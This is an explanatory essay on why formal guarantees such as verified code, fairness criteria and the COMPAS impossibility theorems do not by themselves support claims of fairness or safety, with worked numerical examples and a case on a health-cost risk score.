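# When formal guarantees in AI alignment and fairness deliver what they promise

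## From a mathematical property to a moral claim

A formal guarantee is a proof or test showing that a system has a mathematically defined property under stated assumptions. Engineers have used such guarantees for decades to check compilers and operating systems. More recently, researchers have begun to offer them for systems that score defendants, sort job applicants or train AI models, where the properties have names like fairness, privacy and safety. These names make it easy to move from a formal property to a normative claim, which is a claim about what is right, fair, safe or acceptable. For example, someone might prove that a system meets a condition called fairness and conclude that the system treats people fairly. Such a conclusion is sometimes sound, but the proof alone cannot show whether it is.

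In 2014, computer scientists launched Spliddit, a free website to help people divide things. Housemates tell the site how much each room is worth to them, and an algorithm assigns the rooms and splits the rent. The result is always envy-free, which means that for every housemate, the value of their own room minus its price is at least as large as the value of any other room minus that room's price. Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began, called the site's solutions "provably fair" in its announcement. An article in the student magazine XRDS went further and inferred from envy-freeness that "everyone will be happy with what they receive".

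An envy-free split of rent can still seem unfair to one of the housemates. Ana and Ben are splitting a rent of $1,200. Ana values the large room at $900 and the small one at $300, while Ben values them at $500 and $700. Ana gets the large room, and any price for it from $500 to $900 is envy-free, because neither housemate would prefer the other's room at the other's price. At $900, Ana pays exactly what the room is worth to her, while Ben pays $300 for a room he values at $700. At $700, each pays $200 less than their room is worth to them. Both splits are envy-free, but Ana would hardly call the $900 one fair.

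### The form of a guarantee

Every formal guarantee has the form "under assumptions A, system S has property P." In a 2026 example, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs about them. Here, S is the pair of functions that compress and decompress data. P is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level. A includes the theorem's explicit condition that the data be smaller than one gigabyte and the unstated assumption that the Lean runtime works correctly. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), concluded from this result that AI can already convert production software to a verified form.

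In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes then had an AI agent test the new library with more than 105 million machine-generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in the runtime, which could set aside far too little memory for the data it was about to read. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, because the archive reader lay outside S and the fault in the runtime made A false. P is also narrower than the word "correct" suggests, since a compressor that left every file unchanged would return the original data too.

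Some developers publish their assumptions, A, in full. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* does this for an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware for all other programs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one type of processor and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the model captures every channel through which information could leak. The developers know this is untrue, since timing channels, for instance, fall outside the proof. A reader who hears "secrets do not leak" will probably take it to mean more than the proof shows. seL4's overview of the proofs warns more generally that users may expect behaviour that no property proved so far captures.

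Fairness guarantees also come with conditions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes "shields", components that monitor a decision-making system and intervene when necessary to keep the gap in welfare between two groups below a chosen bound. The theorem guarantees this bound if a condition on the incoming candidates holds. According to the paper, it is up to the user to evaluate whether that guarantee is enough for a given application.

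### Five bridging assumptions

Most of the difficulty lies in that evaluation. A theorem about S mentions fairness only as a label for P, so anyone who wants to conclude that S *is* fair has to supply further premises, called bridging assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) work out the same logic for benchmark scores, the test results researchers use to rank machine-learning models. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, implies an inference I. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image borrowed from the theory of psychological testing, because one failed step can invalidate the inference even if the rest hold.

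Their account also explains why problems tend to appear late. Inferring from a test score how well a model will do on similar data requires three statistical conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, sampled independently from one distribution, and large enough. Inferring that an institution should *use* a decision rule based on the score also requires three things that a larger test set cannot establish: the rule must reflect what is useful, be fair across subgroups, and have no harmful systemic effects.

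Benchmark scores are measurements and not proofs, so the parallel is imperfect, but the structure carries over. In the cases that matter here, five bridging assumptions do most of the work:

1. The value assumption: P captures the value at stake.
2. The measurement assumption: the data measure what P refers to.
3. The deployment assumption: A holds where the system actually runs.
4. The coverage assumption: P covers the people and units that matter.
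5. The response assumption: P survives what people and institutions do with the system.

The value assumption, which failed for Ana, fails less visibly when a designer replaces a broad goal with a narrow one. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) give the example of a college that reduces the purposes of higher education to the future grades of the students it admits. They also point out that the usual ways of scoring a model treat every error of a given type as equally bad, although refusing someone a loan for their education may do far more harm than refusing a similar sum for a holiday home. Two groups can therefore have the same number of wrongful refusals but suffer different amounts of harm.

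Measurement is a separate problem, because even the right property P may refer to something the records do not contain. Lenders' data on past repayment often cover only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their borrowing informally, so the records understate how much their members have repaid. A model whose error rates are equal across groups in these records can therefore still have unequal error rates in practice. Agreement among several indicators does not help much. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias.

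The same work also illustrates the deployment assumption. An AI system for examining eyes matched a reference standard set by ophthalmologists with high sensitivity and specificity, on data collected in the past. Showing that it can guide referrals in a particular clinic requires further evidence from that clinic or one like it. The problem is harder in courts, where a model that predicts re-arrest before trial learns only from defendants whom judges released, since the others had no chance to be re-arrested, but officials apply it to all defendants. Mitchell and colleagues observe that there may be kinds of defendant whom no judge ever released, and the data would contain no re-arrest outcomes for them.

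Carey and Wu (2022) stress in *The Fairness Field Guide* that group statistics protect the average member of a group but guarantee nothing to individuals or subgroups. Black women in the United States have lost discrimination suits because the treatment they complained of did not extend to white women, and so did not count as sex discrimination, or to Black men, and so did not count as race discrimination. A model can likewise pass separate fairness tests for sex and race and still discriminate against Black women.

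Coverage also depends on whether a guarantee applies to one model or to the whole system, because institutions rarely use one model alone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that applying one fair algorithm after another does not always yield a fair algorithm. Suppose an employer uses two screens, each of which passes exactly half of the men and half of the women, and hires only those who pass both. If the same men pass both screens, but every woman who passes one fails the other, the employer hires half of the men and none of the women, even though each screen has equal pass rates. Proofs of software correctness combine more reliably. Components proved against a shared specification, a formal statement of what the system must do, fit together with the guarantee intact, and De Moura's case for rebuilding the world's software rests partly on this. People who move from verified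 software to "verified fairness" may wrongly expect fairness guarantees to combine in the same way.

The response assumption comes last. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) locates unfairness in the decision about how to use a prediction, not in the prediction itself. For example, the same forecast that a defendant will miss a hearing can justify jailing the defendant or sending a text-message reminder. People also adapt to the decisions made about them. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that decisions based on prediction can backfire and leave society worse off if a population changes its behaviour in response.

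When a bridging assumption fails, part of the conclusion can sometimes be kept. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the main measure of progress in computer vision. When other researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how often a model will err on new pictures, but decent evidence of which model is better. Narrowing the claim to fit the evidence is often the honest response, and normative claims can be narrowed too.

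### Counting errors

In debates about fairness, P is usually a statement about a few counts. Suppose a bank runs a model on its existing borrowers, flags those likely to miss a payment within a year, and then waits a year to see who does. Each borrower falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they missed a payment. Here are invented counts for two groups of 1,000 borrowers.

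| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment (true positives) | 480 | 160 |
| Flagged, paid on time (false positives) | 120 | 40 |
| Not flagged, missed a payment (false negatives) | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged, paid on time (true negatives) | 380 | 760 |

The standard measures all come from these numbers, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome: 500 of 1,000 in Group 1 (50%) and 200 of 1,000 in Group 2 (20%).
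- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people *without* the outcome: 120 of 500 (24%) and 40 of 800 (5%).
- The false negative rate is the share the model missed among people *with* the outcome: 20 of 500 (4%) and 40 of 200 (20%).
- The false discovery rate is the share wrongly flagged among people the model *flagged*: 120 of 600 (20%) and 40 of 200 (20%).
- The false positive share is the share wrongly flagged among *everyone* in the group: 120 of 1,000 (12%) and 40 of 1,000 (4%).

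A score is calibrated if each value corresponds to the same observed outcome rate in every group. This model's score has only two values, flagged and not flagged. In both groups, 80% of flagged borrowers and 5% of the others missed a payment, so the model is calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues define a stricter version, calibration within groups, in which the score must also equal the outcome rate. For example, 80% of the people who receive a score of 0.8 must have the outcome.

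The sentence "the model wrongly flags 20% of Group 1" could refer to any of three figures, 24%, 20% or 12%, which matter to different people. A borrower who always pays on time cares about the false positive rate, the chance that the bank will flag someone like them. A loan officer looking at a list of flagged names cares about the false discovery rate, the fraction of those names flagged by mistake, because the officer knows only that they were flagged. The false positive share measures the burden of mistakes on the whole group, and it equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same non-zero share only if their false positive rates differ.

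Whether the model is fair depends on the measure of fairness. A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a reliable borrower in Group 1 is almost five times as likely to be flagged as a reliable borrower in Group 2. Impossibility theorems show that no score can have both calibration and equal error rates unless the base rates match or prediction is perfect, so someone has to choose a measure. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, notes that designers get little guidance in making that choice.

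### The five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known account of how such choices go wrong. Selbst and colleagues criticize abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving everything else out. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that a designer who attributes them to a model inside such a system makes a category error. They describe five "abstraction traps" that result from this error. Each trap casts doubt on one bridging assumption more than on the others.

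The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that has to be fair. A vendor may guarantee a court that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses the tool's thresholds, but the guarantee no longer holds if a judge follows the tool only some of the time. If the tool recommends detention for 30% of each group, and the judge overrides a third of those recommendations for one group and none for the other, the detention rates are 20% and 30%. The coverage assumption fails here because P describes the tool's recommendations, not the judge's orders that determine who is detained.

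Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the portability trap comes from applying that preference to fairness. A firm might move a fairness module from a résumé screen to a pretrial risk tool, even though a false positive wastes an employer's interview in the first setting and puts a defendant in jail in the second. The deployment assumption then fails. Selbst and colleagues add that even moving a tool between two court districts can cause the same problem, because their local concerns can differ enough.

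Selbst and colleagues use the formalism trap to challenge the value assumption. They argue that fairness is partly procedural, depends on context and is politically contestable, and that a formula captures none of these features. Their example of procedure comes from employment law, under which firing a worker because of race is illegal but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. They also argue that mathematics cannot be used to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness, and suggest that no definition may be adequate, though others dispute this last point.

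The ripple effect trap is a failure to see how a new tool changes the setting around it, and it threatens the response assumption. The questionnaire behind COMPAS, a criminal risk score, asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses how the answer will be used has a reason to lie, and lies make a model built on honest answers less reliable. Judges may also respond to the score, some by deferring to it because it looks rigorous and others by resenting it. A court that sees a risk score at every sentencing may gradually give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score.

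Solutionism, the remaining trap, is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged with non-violent crimes by default, without scoring anyone. This trap fits the five assumptions less closely than the others do. The nearest match is the value assumption, because P covers only versions of a tool, not the option of doing without one. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that a court can satisfy a fairness definition by distributing bail and detention evenly, even though both may be unacceptable.

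None of the traps is mainly about the measurement assumption. Selbst and colleagues mention it in passing, when they ask designers to check that the outcome a tool predicts is the one the data record, and when they wonder whether failure to appear in court is in practice a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for poverty. They advise designers to go through the traps in reverse order, asking whether to build the tool at all before asking what to prove about it.

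## The COMPAS risk score and the fairness impossibility theorems

COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, drew most researchers into the debate over fair prediction. In 2016, reporters concluded in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants, while Northpointe, the company that sold it, concluded that it was not. Each side relied on a different formal property, and the same court records supported both sets of figures. Theorists then proved that a score can have both properties only in special cases, and many readers took the proofs to mean that fair prediction is impossible.

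### The 2016 dispute

Northpointe created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. The software produces several scores from a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. ProPublica counted 137 questions, but according to Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. None of the questions asks about race, and the company keeps the exact formula secret. The disputed score predicts whether someone will commit a new offence within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

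ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward sheriff, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and they treated any score above "low" as a flag. These are their counts for the two largest groups and the resulting rates.

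| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The charge of bias rested on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score.

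Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion. The company pointed to the last row of the table. COMPAS was wrong about 37% of the Black defendants it flagged and 41% of the white defendants it flagged. The share of flagged people who do have the outcome is the positive predictive value (PPV), which is one minus the false discovery rate. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity, and COMPAS came close to it. The company also argued that the score ranked people about equally well in both groups, and ProPublica's own analysis supports this. When one of two defendants reoffended sooner, the score ranked that person as the higher risk 62.5% of the time among white defendants and 62.3% among Black defendants. Northpointe's earlier study had found 69% and 67%.

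Both sides used the same flawed data. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had kept some reoffenders they had followed for less than two years but dropped non-reoffenders with equally short follow-up. This mistake inflates the base rates and the PPVs but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. The data also record arrests rather than crimes, so someone who reoffended without being caught counts as a non-reoffender.

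US courts still use COMPAS. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider its scores at sentencing if they also receive warnings about its limitations. Northpointe merged with other firms in January 2017 to form equivant, which now owns the tool. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that the use of COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups. The county could not have predicted this from predictive parity or equal error rates, since both describe the score and not how judges use it.

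### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates while keeping predictive parity. The proof uses an equation that takes three steps to derive.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them will reoffend and (1 − p)N will not. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate, so the number of true positives is

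TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR. N cancels, which leaves

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, so the false positive rates can differ only if p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending, differs. The following calculation uses two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

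| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 175 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 250 |
| People wrongly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it finds the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2. A more accurate tool would shrink the gap but not the ratio. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10% in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 10% and 3.3%, still a ratio of three to one. At these base rates, a tool with the same PPV and FNR in both groups can have equal false positive rates only if its flags are never wrong, in which case both rates are zero.

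In Broward County the odds of reoffending were about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS correctly flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white reoffenders, which its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants only partly offset. So the identity shows that COMPAS had to have *some* imbalance in its error rates, but not that the imbalance had to take this form or be this large.

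Chouldechova describes three ways to adjust a tool like this. Its designers can equalise PPVs and false positive rates and let false negative rates differ, equalise PPVs and false negative rates and let false positive rates differ, or give up predictive parity and equalise both error rates. Under the first option, bringing the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white level with a PPV of 59% would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Because keeping predictive parity can raise an error rate this much, she suggests that giving it up may sometimes be best.

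She also calculated how the imbalance would affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged people a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the difference between the two sentence lengths multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds ten months, Black defendants who do not reoffend serve on average 2.1 months more than white defendants who do not. Among those who do reoffend, the gap is about two months. The difference in false positive rates persisted when she compared only defendants with similar numbers of prior offences, or only those charged with misdemeanours.

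The arithmetic holds whether a flag harms or helps the person flagged, but the moral significance of the result depends on which it does. US federal courts use another score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high score can bring help. A programme of this kind with COMPAS's error rates would overlook nearly half of the white people who needed help.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

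Chouldechova's result concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** As before, each score must equal the outcome rate.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
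- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions generalise equal false positive and false negative rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Either case makes this possible. When base rates are equal, for example, a designer can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, although that score would be useless to a judge.

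The proof needs only school algebra. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people with the outcome. For instance, ten people with a score of 0.8 contribute eight to the total, and eight of them have the outcome. The average score in a group is therefore equal to its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. A share 1 − p of each group averages x and a share p averages y, so

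(1 − p)x + py = p.

This equation simplifies to x + y = 1 at a base rate of 50% and to 3x + y = 1 at 25%. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 0, so y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone without the outcome must have a score of 0 and everyone with it a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same result.

The impossibility theorems apply to risk scores however they are produced. A judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same constraint as software, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not avoid the conflict between fairness criteria.

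### From incompatible properties to impossible fairness

The theorems prove that certain properties cannot hold together outside special cases, but many scholars have drawn a stronger conclusion. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) collects several examples, including Mayson's statement that "Race neutrality is not attainable". This conclusion also requires the premise that each of the incompatible properties is necessary for fairness. That premise is a version of the value assumption, and algebra cannot establish it. Someone who thinks that fairness requires calibration but not balance can accept both theorems and see no dilemma.

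Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to resolve conflicts between definitions of fairness. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The opposite mistake is to use the theorems to excuse COMPAS because its error rates had to differ. They had to differ only given predictive parity, and a county that cared more about error rates could have chosen a tool without it. Amsterdam did something similar when it tried to equalise the burden of mistakes in its welfare-fraud model. Northpointe needed to argue that predictive parity is the property that matters, and ProPublica needed to argue that equal error rates are. The philosophical literature that followed is largely an attempt to supply these arguments.

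### Which criteria matter

Hedden looks for a prediction that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates. If a fair prediction can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

Suppose each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies between coins. People then go at random into room A or room B. The best way to predict whose coins will land heads is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins with each label land heads at exactly the labelled rate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

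| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This method violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups. Yet reading the labels does not seem to wrong anyone because of the room they are in. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fair prediction, so the theorems do not show that fair prediction is impossible.

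The rooms have different error rates because the people in room A are clear cases, with coins far from 0.5, while those in room B are close calls. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel had made the same point about real decisions. An error rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people, so error rates can differ between groups even if the decision-maker always treats equally risky people the same.

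For example, suppose that everyone has either a 20% or a 60% risk of reoffending, and a court detains everyone at 60%. Group 1 has 500 people at each level. Group 2 has 800 people at 20% and 200 at 60%. The false positive rate is 33% in Group 1 (200 of 600) and 11% in Group 2 (80 of 720). To bring Group 1 down to 11% without detaining anyone at 20%, the court would have to release two thirds of Group 1's 60% defendants while still detaining every 60% defendant in Group 2. About 200 of the people released would reoffend, and if they mostly offend close to home, most of their victims would be from Group 1. In the summary of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel says that rules of this kind can harm the groups they were designed to protect. He argues that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available.

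These arguments do not vindicate Northpointe. Hedden says that his example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and being in one does not affect how a coin lands. He also limits his claim to predictions, and allows that a fair prediction can feed into an unfair decision. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a tool like COMPAS estimates a person's risk from what similar people did. They argue that this difference is morally important, and that fairness criteria which are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. The difference is also a problem for Goel's proposal, because defendants have no label giving their true risk. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the estimates will be wrong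 about who is similarly risky.

Calibration, the one remaining criterion, also guarantees less than it appears to. Suppose half of a group have a 10% risk of reoffending and half have a 50% risk, but a designer ignores the difference and gives everyone a score of 0.3. The score is calibrated, because 30% of the group will reoffend. A court that detains everyone who scores above 0.25 will then detain the low-risk half too. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and Goel says it provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

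The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. But everyone belongs to many groups, and COMPAS was roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. No imperfect score can be calibrated for *every* group, since one possible group consists of all the people who will reoffend, so someone has to decide which groups the guarantee should cover.

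Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects the priority of predictive accuracy for a different reason. She argues that fairness usually concerns what a judge should *do*, while a score's equal accuracy for two groups bears on what a judge should *believe* about a defendant. She defends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, which reflects how a decision procedure trades one kind of mistake against the other. If the procedure is more cautious with one group and more lenient with another, there is reason to suspect that it gives their interests different weight.

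COMPAS looks suspicious by this measure. Among Black defendants it produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives, a ratio of about three to two. Among white defendants it produced 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of about three to four. Chouldechova's identity does not make this difference inevitable. In the worked example above, the groups have unequal base rates and equal PPVs, yet each has as many false positives as false negatives (150 of each in Group 1 and 75 of each in Group 2).

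Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves, so her view is compatible with Hedden's coin example. Room A has three false positives for each false negative and room B has one, but an investigation will find an innocent explanation. Hedden agrees that violations of his ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness. ProPublica's figures seem best read the same way, as good grounds for investigating how Broward County scored and detained people, but not enough to settle whether it treated them unfairly.

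### Approximate fairness

The theorems concern exact equality, which no county would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict persists in the limit when small differences are allowed. As the violations of their three conditions shrink to zero, either the difference in base rates or the error in prediction must also shrink to zero. But this doesn't establish how large that difference and error can be when violations of, say, five percentage points are acceptable.

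A tool can often come close to equalizing PPV and both error rates across groups. At the base rates in ProPublica's data, a tool could have a PPV of 65% and a false negative rate of 50% for Black defendants, and 60% and 45% for white defendants. The identity then gives false positive rates of 28.5% and 23.8%, so the groups differ by no more than five points on each measure. Chouldechova noted in 2017 that allowing PPVs to differ slightly makes a wide range of error rates possible.

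In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues mapped this range by dividing each rate into steps of one percentage point and using a computer to count the combinations that satisfy the identity. When they let PPVs and both error rates differ between groups by up to five points, they found many solutions wherever base rates differed by less than 20 points. They found the most solutions when both base rates were near 50%.

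They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and census records, and found some for most of the tasks. They found none for a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4% for female and 11% for male students, or for a German exam with base rates of 27% in rural and 9% in urban areas. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and solutions existed only if the model selected between 5% and 10% of patients.

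These results are less encouraging than they sound, for two reasons. First, Bell and colleagues had an optimiser pick suitable sets of people whose outcomes were already known, rather than training models that met the criteria. They reasoned that some model could pick the same sets, if only by looking people up by row number, but a real tool has to work from information available in advance. Second, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference. If the tool in the worked example flagged only 10% of reoffenders instead of 70%, the false positive rates would be 4.3% and 1.4%. These rates would pass a five-point test, although people who will not reoffend would still be three times as likely to be flagged in Group 1. This is one reason approximate fairness becomes easier to achieve when a tool selects few people.

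*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many trained models that were approximately fair by several incompatible measures. The paper concludes that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

Other researchers relax the criteria or apply them to different parts of a system. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, and show that it can hold alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) show that a designer can sometimes calibrate the scores and also equalise error rates in the decisions based on them. A judge would then see scores that mean the same thing in each group, and defendants would face equal chances of a mistake across groups.

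Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. The labels on Hedden's coins are perfectly calibrated, but the resulting predictions have PPVs of 75% and 60%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making decisions from calibrated scores that achieves predictive parity. If the scores are slightly off, the difference in PPVs is at most twice the largest calibration error, so scores that are wrong by up to three percentage points can produce a difference of up to six.

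*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people's behavior depends partly on the rule used to classify them, a designer can choose a rule that satisfies both predictive parity and equal error rates. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity because, unless flags are never wrong, both can hold only if the rule makes the base rates equal. Whether it would do so in a criminal court depends on defendants responding to incentives as the model assumes, and that assumption is strong.

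*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), the most general of the recent results, proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion it considers compares the average of some quantity across two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list will still fail some other test. This holds even when base rates are equal. The proof treats any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, but Hedden's two rooms show that groups can differ without anyone being wronged. The difference that a checklist misses can also be tiny in practice. In the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the best two criteria were applied.

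Smola and Smola also calculate the minimum unfairness of a useful prediction. For a yes-or-no flag, they measure unfairness as the gap between the groups' flagging rates plus the larger of the gaps in their error rates. This sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's signal, which is the rate at which it flags people who will reoffend minus the rate at which it flags people who will not. In ProPublica's table, the base rates differ by 12 points and the signal is at most 0.29, so the minimum is about 3.5 points. The actual sum is 45 points, from a 24-point gap in flagging rates and a 21-point gap in false positive rates.

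Most of that gap was therefore avoidable, but with a trade-off. A tool with about the same signal as COMPAS could have a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. At Broward's base rates, its flags would be right 66% of the time for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. A county could thus replace a 21-point difference in false positive rates with a 12-point difference in PPV. With a score like COMPAS, this would probably require a different cut-off for each race, which many designers assume anti-discrimination law forbids. Hellman argues that the law allows racial classifications in some contexts, and that designers who believe otherwise make their tools less fair and accurate than they could be.

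## The health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the COMPAS dispute, the two sides disagreed about which formal property a fair score needs. In another well-known case, the problem was what the data measured. US hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial score that predicted medical bills rather than illness. Its predictions of those bills were close to calibrated for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The measurement assumption, one of the bridging assumptions, failed because medical bills were a poor proxy for illness.

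### Equal costs, unequal illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital. Health systems use it to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The algorithm used diagnoses, medications, costs and other data from the previous year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race.

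The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They also knew which quantity the developers had trained the algorithm to predict (its *label*), which outside auditors rarely learn. The label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. To test the score, they asked whether Black and white patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

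E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

The answer depended on what they used for Y.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

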